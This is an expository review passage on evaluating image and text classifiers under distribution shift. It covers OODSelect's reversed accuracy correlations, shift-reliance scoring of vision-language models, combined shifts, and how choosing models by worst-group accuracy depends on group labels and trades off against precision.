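A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues search for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

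1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data.
2. Record which examples in the shifted test set each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a number $S$, and look for the $S$ shifted examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Recalculate the correlation for models that played no part in the search.

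Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so step 3 gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \mathrm{Acc}^{\,s}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\,\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of example $j$, and the second term keeps the weights' total close to $S$. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

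| Dataset | Models | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
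| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, photographs and drawings | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation for the chest X-rays was 0.86 on the whole shifted test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on the whole set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

These shares overstate how many examples have the reversed relation, because adding examples that every model gets right makes a subset larger without changing which models do better on it. Suppose a strong model classifies 40% of 1,000 images correctly and a weaker one 60%. If we add 9,000 images that both get right, their accuracies are 94% and 96%, so the weaker model still leads on a subset ten times as large. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the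 worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. Those models had the lowest average accuracy over those patients, but they didn't necessarily fail on most of them.

### Could selection alone produce these subsets?

A search through thousands of examples will always find some on which strong models fail and weak ones succeed by chance. The fourth step guards against this, because a coincidence among one set of models shouldn't recur in another. Models of similar design may share their mistakes, so Salaudeen and colleagues also repeated the chest X-ray analysis with entirely different types of network in the two sets. The negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear.

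Other comparisons suggest that the subsets aren't arbitrary. Randomly chosen subsets showed a strong positive correlation, as the full test sets did. Subsets of the examples that CLIP judged least like the training data often showed a positive correlation too. Subsets of different sizes, selected independently, overlapped more than chance would predict. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave similar results.

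None of this shows that a spurious feature caused the reversal. Wrong labels would have the same effect in a two-class task. A model that predicts the true class 90% of the time matches only 10% of the wrong labels, while one that predicts it 70% of the time matches 30% of them. Better models would therefore score lower on mislabelled examples, including models outside the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that they have ruled out label noise and general difficulty, because the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. But if nearly every model fails on an example, its score varies too little to produce a strong correlation in either direction, whatever the cause of the failures. Their results for vision-language models, which they tested without any extra training, are better evidence. On the selected subsets, these models' accuracies correlated positively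 with their accuracies on familiar data, at 0.62 or more in all five image collections. If most of the reversal came from wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have done worse as well. (This assumes that they could do the tasks. If their answers were close to guesses, a shared tendency to favour one label could also produce a positive correlation.)

Inspecting the subsets gives only limited help in identifying which feature causes the reversal. In the chest X-rays, the share of images without any finding was similar in the subset (39%) and the full set (38%). The share with a condition recorded as "Pleural Other" was 68%, compared with 61%, and there were also significant differences by sex, race and the presence of medical devices. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the rest included more bobcats in the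 centre of the frame in daylight. The researchers also asked other models to describe what distinguished the subsets, but the answers were inconsistent. OODSelect therefore shows that an average can hide a reversed relation, which undermines the optimistic reading of accuracy on the line. To show that a particular feature causes the reversal, researchers would have to edit that feature or collect new examples with and without it.

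Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise similar doubts about tests on shifted text in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare question-answering models' results on shifted test sets with specific failures documented in earlier research, and challenge the assumption that these test sets capture the failures that matter in use.

### Multiplying reliance by shift

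Instead of hoping that a test set contains the right shift, we can measure a model's reliance and the size of the shift separately. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, do this to choose between vision-language models that answer questions such as "Is there a fork?" A scene can suggest the wrong answer, for example when a photograph shows a plate and a knife but no fork. Their score for model $f$ on a target dataset is

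$$\text{score}_f = \text{source error}_f + \sum_j R_{fj}\, d_j$$

where $R_{fj}$ is the model's reliance on cue $j$ and $d_j$ is the share of target questions on which that cue points to the wrong answer. With one cue, this has the same straight-line form as accuracy at different shift levels.

Mohammad and Younis measure reliance on the scene by digitally erasing an object from 100 labelled images, leaving the objects that usually accompany it, and asking the model whether the erased object is there. They then ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Reliance is the average probability of a wrong answer to the first question minus the average for the second, so the effects of the editing should largely cancel out.

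To estimate the shift, a separate detector flags target questions whose object seems to be missing although its usual companions are present. If the detector flags a share $q$ of the questions, the estimated shift is

$$\hat d = \frac{q - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

If it flags 50% of the questions and has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimate is 57%. Measuring these two rates takes 650 to 1,200 labelled questions from the target data.

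Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 45 points, while model B has a source error of 15% and a reliance of 5 points. If 2% of the target questions mislead, their predicted errors are 5.9% and 15.1%, so the test would reveal almost nothing about A's reliance. The predicted errors are equal if 25% of the questions mislead. If 80% mislead, they are 41% for A and 19% for B.

The results are consistent with this. Mohammad and Younis chose among 21 candidate models, either by source error alone or by the full score. For each method, the table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen model's error was than the best candidate's.

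| Test questions | Share that mislead | Chosen by source error | Chosen by full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | about 2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Edited images | 50% | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| Objects the scene suggests, half of them absent | about 50% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Mostly misleading, COCO | 80% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Mostly misleading, OpenImages | 80% | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Mostly misleading, Objects365 | 80% | 12.5 | 0.4 |

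The correlation between the reliance term and the models' errors rose with the estimated shift. When few questions were misleading, using the full score didn't change which model was chosen. On new images from OpenImages and Objects365, with the choices fixed in advance, the model chosen by the full score had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by source error alone. A large shift doesn't penalise models that hardly rely on the cue, and the same advance prediction failed on COCO, where nearly all the models answered most of the misleading questions correctly.

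The practical advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. With 650 labelled questions like those in the test set, choosing the model with the fewest errors came within 0.4 points of choosing by the full score on OpenImages and Objects365, and beat it on COCO. But with the full score, the same 650 labels also work for other test sets from the same collection, whether few or most of their questions are misleading.

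Reliance is also specific to the cue. Mohammad and Younis pasted labels naming absent objects onto images and measured how often models then said that the object was there. Across nine models not used to design the score, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how strongly real handwritten stickers misled them. Reliance on pasted sentences denying that a visible object was there had a correlation of −0.50 with the stickers' effect. Even the label measure didn't improve the choice of model on the sticker photographs, because source error was a poor guide to how well the models recognised those objects without stickers. In a separate test of ten vision-language models on Waterbirds images, swapping the backgrounds barely changed accuracy, whereas misleading text in the image or the question had large effects on some models. Testing the benchmark's original spurious feature, the background,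 may therefore reveal little about which features such models rely on.

### Several shifts at once

The score adds up the effects of different cues as though they were independent. Mohammad and Younis combined cues on Waterbirds and compared the drop in accuracy with the sum of the separate drops. In 36% of cases the combined drop was more than 10 points smaller than the sum, and in 8% it was more than 10 points larger. Part of the shortfall in the combined drop is unavoidable, because accuracy can't fall below zero.

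*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied combinations of shifts on a larger scale. It used the three kinds of shift that Wiles and colleagues had distinguished (spurious correlations, rare feature values and unseen ones), and let each affect a different attribute. In a dataset of simple shapes, for example, all the training squares might be red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue, while one background colour never appears. The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often, so a model that relies on colour scores worse. The study trained more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test sets, and compared 26 methods.

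Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones to it made little difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with the others. Simple augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) did best overall.

This last result seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that gains under spurious correlations didn't extend to new attributes. The methods tested may explain the difference. Augmentation exposes a model to more varied images, so it could help with all three kinds of shift, whereas giving more weight to rare groups can't supply a missing group. Jeon and colleagues also combined different kinds of shift, so their results are weak evidence about two spurious correlations in the same dataset. On UrbanCars, methods that reduced reliance on one spurious feature increased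 it on the other.

These results are partly reassuring for tests that change one thing at a time. Such tests can give a rough idea of which methods are more robust, but we can't add up their results to predict accuracy under a combined shift. If one shift lowers accuracy by 25 points and another by 10, adding them gives a drop of 35, but the combined drop may be close to 25 if the harder shift dominates. On UrbanCars, adding the single gaps would underestimate the drop, because the joint gap for standard training was far larger than their sum. A combined test set would reveal this larger drop, but we would also need the two single-shift tests to tell how much of it came from each feature and how much from their combination.

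## What changes when models are selected by worst-group accuracy?

Researchers use worst-group accuracy (WGA) both to test a finished model and to decide which model to keep. Training usually produces many candidates. Each combination of settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), gives a different model. Each training run also produces a new candidate, called a checkpoint, after every pass through the data. Researchers keep the candidate that scores best on the validation set, so the validation score in effect determines the final model, as *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out.

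Suppose one checkpoint has an average accuracy of 96% and a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 60%, and an earlier one from the same run has 94% and 80%. Selecting by average accuracy keeps the first, while selecting by WGA keeps the second. But selecting by WGA requires group labels for the validation images. A method can therefore benefit from group information even if its training uses none.

### Group information enters through the validation set

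The effect can be large even for standard training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the WGA of standard training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. They suggest that large values of both keep the model about equally confident on aligned and conflicting examples, which makes it less likely to rely on the spurious feature.

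Methods that infer the groups have more to tune. JTT, for example, gives extra weight to the mistakes of a partly trained model, so someone has to decide when to stop training that first model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that researchers typically make this choice with group-labelled validation data, which brings back the supervision these methods were meant to avoid. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* selects every method's checkpoint by WGA, including methods that use no group labels in training. This treats the methods alike, but the scores don't measure how well they would do if no group labels were available.

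Group labels on validation data can even make up for poor information about the training groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) automatically tunes a method to lower the worst group's validation loss. The method often assigned unlabelled training examples to the wrong groups, but validation WGA was much less affected. This alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the tuning targeted the worst group in the same validation data.

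Some results tables now show how each method uses group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) has a separate symbol for group labels used only in tuning and early stopping. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish methods that use validation group labels only for selection from methods that use them to fit part of the model. Their own method does both, fitting a new last layer to each of several checkpoints on group-balanced validation data and keeping the combination with the highest validation WGA. Hill and colleagues found that the gains from refitting the last layer come mainly from better group balance, so the refitting relies substantially on group labels.

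Wang, Li and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 87.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best other method with the same access. The other methods' scores come from published papers with different protocols, so the method may not account for the whole 3.1-point difference. The paper's controlled comparison of two versions of the method is more informative about selection. Their WGAs were about 79% and 69% before the last layer was refitted, but 90.3% and 90.6% afterwards. Selecting by the earlier scores would have favored the first version, even though refitting removed its advantage.

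### What happens without group labels

Yang and colleagues (2023) compared training methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best on the validation data and repeated the training with three random seeds. When the validation data had no group labels, they selected by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label. This lowered test WGA by less than 2 points on average compared with selecting by WGA. The average may understate the loss, because two of the 12 datasets have no attribute labels, which makes the two criteria identical there.

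They also used six of the datasets to test different rules for choosing when to stop training. The table shows how many points of test WGA each rule lost compared with the best stopping point.

| Selection rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
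| AUROC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −3.2 | −8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Overall accuracy is a poor criterion for selecting models when one label is rare. Few people in CelebA are blond, so a model can gain overall accuracy by answering "not blond" more often, even though it then misclassifies more blond men. Selecting by worst-class accuracy rules out such models, but a model can still have high worst-class accuracy while doing poorly on a small group within a class. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set. If the validation set has similar proportions, raising accuracy on blond men by 30 points raises accuracy on the blond class by only 1.7 points.

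Puli and colleagues tested selection without group labels more directly. They compared standard training, JTT, Correct-n-Contrast and four versions of their own method, margin control. Correct-n-Contrast trains a network to represent examples with the same label similarly, even if their inferred groups differ. Margin control changes the loss so that raising the model's confidence beyond a certain point doesn't lower the loss further. They selected settings and stopping points once by validation WGA and once by the mean of the class accuracies. The table shows test WGA under each rule.

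| Method | CelebA, by WGA | CelebA, no group labels | CivilComments, by WGA | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% | 53.3% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Margin control, mean of four versions | 81.2% | 73.0% | 68.9% | 66.6% |

On CelebA, JTT was 2.4 points better than standard training when Puli and colleagues selected by WGA, but 4.2 points worse when they selected without group labels. The selection rule changed JTT's score by 22 points. These are averages of only two runs, and standard training's score of 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the 2.4-point and 4.2-point differences are uncertain. But Yang and colleagues found the same reversal. Without any group labels, JTT had a WGA of 48.3% on CelebA and 51.0% on CivilComments, compared with 57.6%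 and 63.2% for standard training.

On CelebA, margin control lost 8 points, less than JTT did. On Waterbirds, JTT lost nothing and margin control lost about 2 points. The Waterbirds results are weak evidence that selection works without group labels, because the standard validation set has half of each bird type on each background. The mean of the two class accuracies on that set is therefore exactly the group-balanced accuracy. The person selecting the model can compute it without group labels only because the people who built the set used those labels to balance it.

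### When worst-group accuracy falls during training

The stopping point matters most when WGA rises and then falls during training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found this pattern with two common class-balancing methods: upsampling, which draws examples of the rarer class more often, and upweighting, which multiplies their loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA collapsed over long training runs with both methods, ending no higher than without class balancing.

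They attribute the collapse to the network memorising the smallest group. With upsampling on CelebA, each photograph of a blond person appears about 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond person. The network therefore trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 blond men, and eventually memorises those images instead of learning to recognise blond hair on men.

The researchers deliberately trained without early stopping and, on CelebA, for about three times the usual number of steps. They note that a well-tuned stopping point seems to prevent the collapse. But finding that point requires a validation score that drops when accuracy on the smallest group drops, and average accuracy barely changes. A good published worst-group accuracy for upsampling may therefore depend as much on group-labelled validation data as on the balancing.

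A third method, subsetting, discards examples of the common class until the classes are equal. It avoided the collapse on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man. On Waterbirds it lowered WGA, because it cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues then combined subsetting with upsampling by discarding only some of the common class and upsampling the rare class until the two were equal. This did better than all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse, but subsetting still did better.

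### Averaging the worst few groups

Selecting by WGA is also statistically noisy, because the score often depends on a few validation examples. Suppose two checkpoints have true accuracies of 80% and 85% on the worst group. If their sampling errors are independent, we will pick the wrong one about a third of the time with 25 validation examples from that group, and about 3% of the time with 400. The lowest measured group accuracy underestimates true WGA on average, but choosing the highest of many such minimums favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The selected checkpoint therefore needs a separate test set.

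*ShakyPrepend* (2026) shows that the benefit of tuning for the worst group's loss depends on sample size. With 26,000 training points, tuning for either the worst group's loss or the total loss improved whichever loss was targeted. With 260, tuning for the worst group's loss was unreliable and could leave that group with a higher loss than tuning for the total did.

Having many groups can create a further problem. *Stylized Meta-Album*, which combines $K$ image classes with $K$ artistic styles, tuned each method with Bayesian optimisation. This technique uses the scores of earlier settings to choose which to try next. On hard datasets with many groups, WGA was often close to zero whatever the settings, so it gave the search little guidance. The paper therefore tried selecting by top-M worst-group accuracy, the average over the M worst groups. Suppose the three worst groups have accuracies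 of 0%, 0% and 0% under one setting and 0%, 10% and 20% under another. WGA is zero for both, but the top-3 average is 0% for the first and 10% for the second, and the search can use that difference.

They tested this on a texture dataset with SUBG, which discards training examples until all groups are the same size. For each $K$, they ran 50 experiments with different classes, styles and random seeds. Selecting by the top-3 average gave a higher test WGA than selecting by WGA when $K$ was 4 or more (at least 16 groups). It did not do so with four groups, where the top-3 average leaves out only the best group. With 64 groups, even selecting by plain accuracy gave a slightly higher test WGA than selecting by WGA.

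The final score was plain WGA in every case, so the new rule produced its gain on a measure it had not directly selected for. However, the validation groups were very small. The texture dataset has about 120 images per combination of class and style, and at most 24 of them went into validation. The advantage of the top-3 average might shrink with larger groups, since each group's accuracy would be less noisy. The top-3 average also requires the same group labels as WGA.

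### Worst-group accuracy against precision

Selecting models by WGA can make other measures worse. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have higher group-balanced accuracy but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. WGA depends on how many members of each group the model gets right, not on how many other examples it wrongly gives the same label.

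Suppose a test for a disease covers 100 people who have it (positives) and 9,900 who don't (negatives), and each class forms one group. The table compares two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positives | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy on negatives | 99% | 92% |
| Positives found | 50 | 90 |
| False alarms | 99 | 792 |
| WGA | 50% | 90% |
| Precision on positives | 34% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.5% | 92.0% |

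Selecting by WGA favours Model 2, which finds 40 more people with the disease but raises 693 more false alarms. This may be right for a cheap screening test and wrong for a decision to operate. The drop in precision is so large because positives are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of positives, and $A_+$ and $A_-$ are the accuracies on positives and negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi A_+}{\pi A_+ + (1-\pi)(1-A_-)}$$

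With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same two models would have precisions of 98% and 92%.

Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between WGA and precision fundamental, which seems too strong. A model with accuracies of 90% on positives and 99% on negatives would have a WGA of 90% and a precision of 48%, better than Model 1 on both. The trade-off is unavoidable if a model finds more positives only by giving positive answers more readily, but not if it gets better at telling the two classes apart. Among the models they trained, a higher WGA often came with lower precision, so both are worth reporting.

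### Selection without group labels in 2026

Several 2026 papers try to select models without true group labels. The simplest rule, choosing the lowest average validation loss, can fail badly. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a more elaborate group-free rule, but it made the same choice as the lowest-loss rule in every run. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with a matched continuation of training, but WGA was 12.6 points lower (interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that selecting for WGA requires group labels or a justified substitute for them.

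One substitute is to estimate the groups. Where true labels are missing, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* selects the settings of the group-based methods it compares by worst-group validation accuracy on estimated groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds the estimate into the model. Its classifier is a tree that splits each class into an "easy" branch, for training examples it classified correctly, and a "hard" branch for the rest. It can then split the branches again. To choose the number of splits, the researchers group the validation examples by the branch that the model predicts for them, and take the lowest accuracy on any of these groups as a pseudo-WGA. They stop adding splits when

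$$\text{pseudo-WGA} < p^* - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}}$$

where $p^*$ is the best pseudo-WGA so far and $n$ is the size of the worst group. If $p^*$ is 85% and $n$ is 100, they tolerate a drop of 7 points, so that sampling noise alone rarely stops the process.

The paper reports that pseudo-WGA follows true WGA closely on its benchmarks. But the examples in each of these groups all have the same predicted class, so accuracy on a group is a form of precision. In the disease example, with one branch per class, pseudo-WGA would be 34% for Model 1 and 10% for Model 2, so it would favour Model 1, which has the lower WGA. The agreement may not extend to data with very rare classes.

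Kumar avoids having to choose a stopping point. He trains a network on Waterbirds until it fits the training data, then blurs every training image and checks whether the prediction changes. Blurring should change the prediction more often for images that the network memorised individually than for images that it classified by a shared rule, such as the background. It changed the prediction for about 70% of the images whose background conflicted with the bird type, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. He then retrained the network, sampling equally from four groups defined by the label and whether the prediction had changed.

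WGA rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups. Because he reports the accuracy on all four groups, we can calculate how the retrained model does on other measures, in the test set's proportions and in the training set's:

| Measure | Standard training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Average accuracy, test proportions | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Average accuracy, training proportions | 97.0% | 96.0% |
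| Precision on waterbirds, test proportions | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| Precision on waterbirds, training proportions | 95.2% | 90.2% |

Average accuracy and precision also improve when half of the images are conflicting, but both get worse when only 5% are. In the training proportions, landbirds on land make up 73% of the images, and the retrained model calls 2.2% of them waterbirds, up from 0.3%. Kumar tested only one dataset, one random seed and one blur strength, so it is still unclear how well the method would work elsewhere without group labels to tune it.
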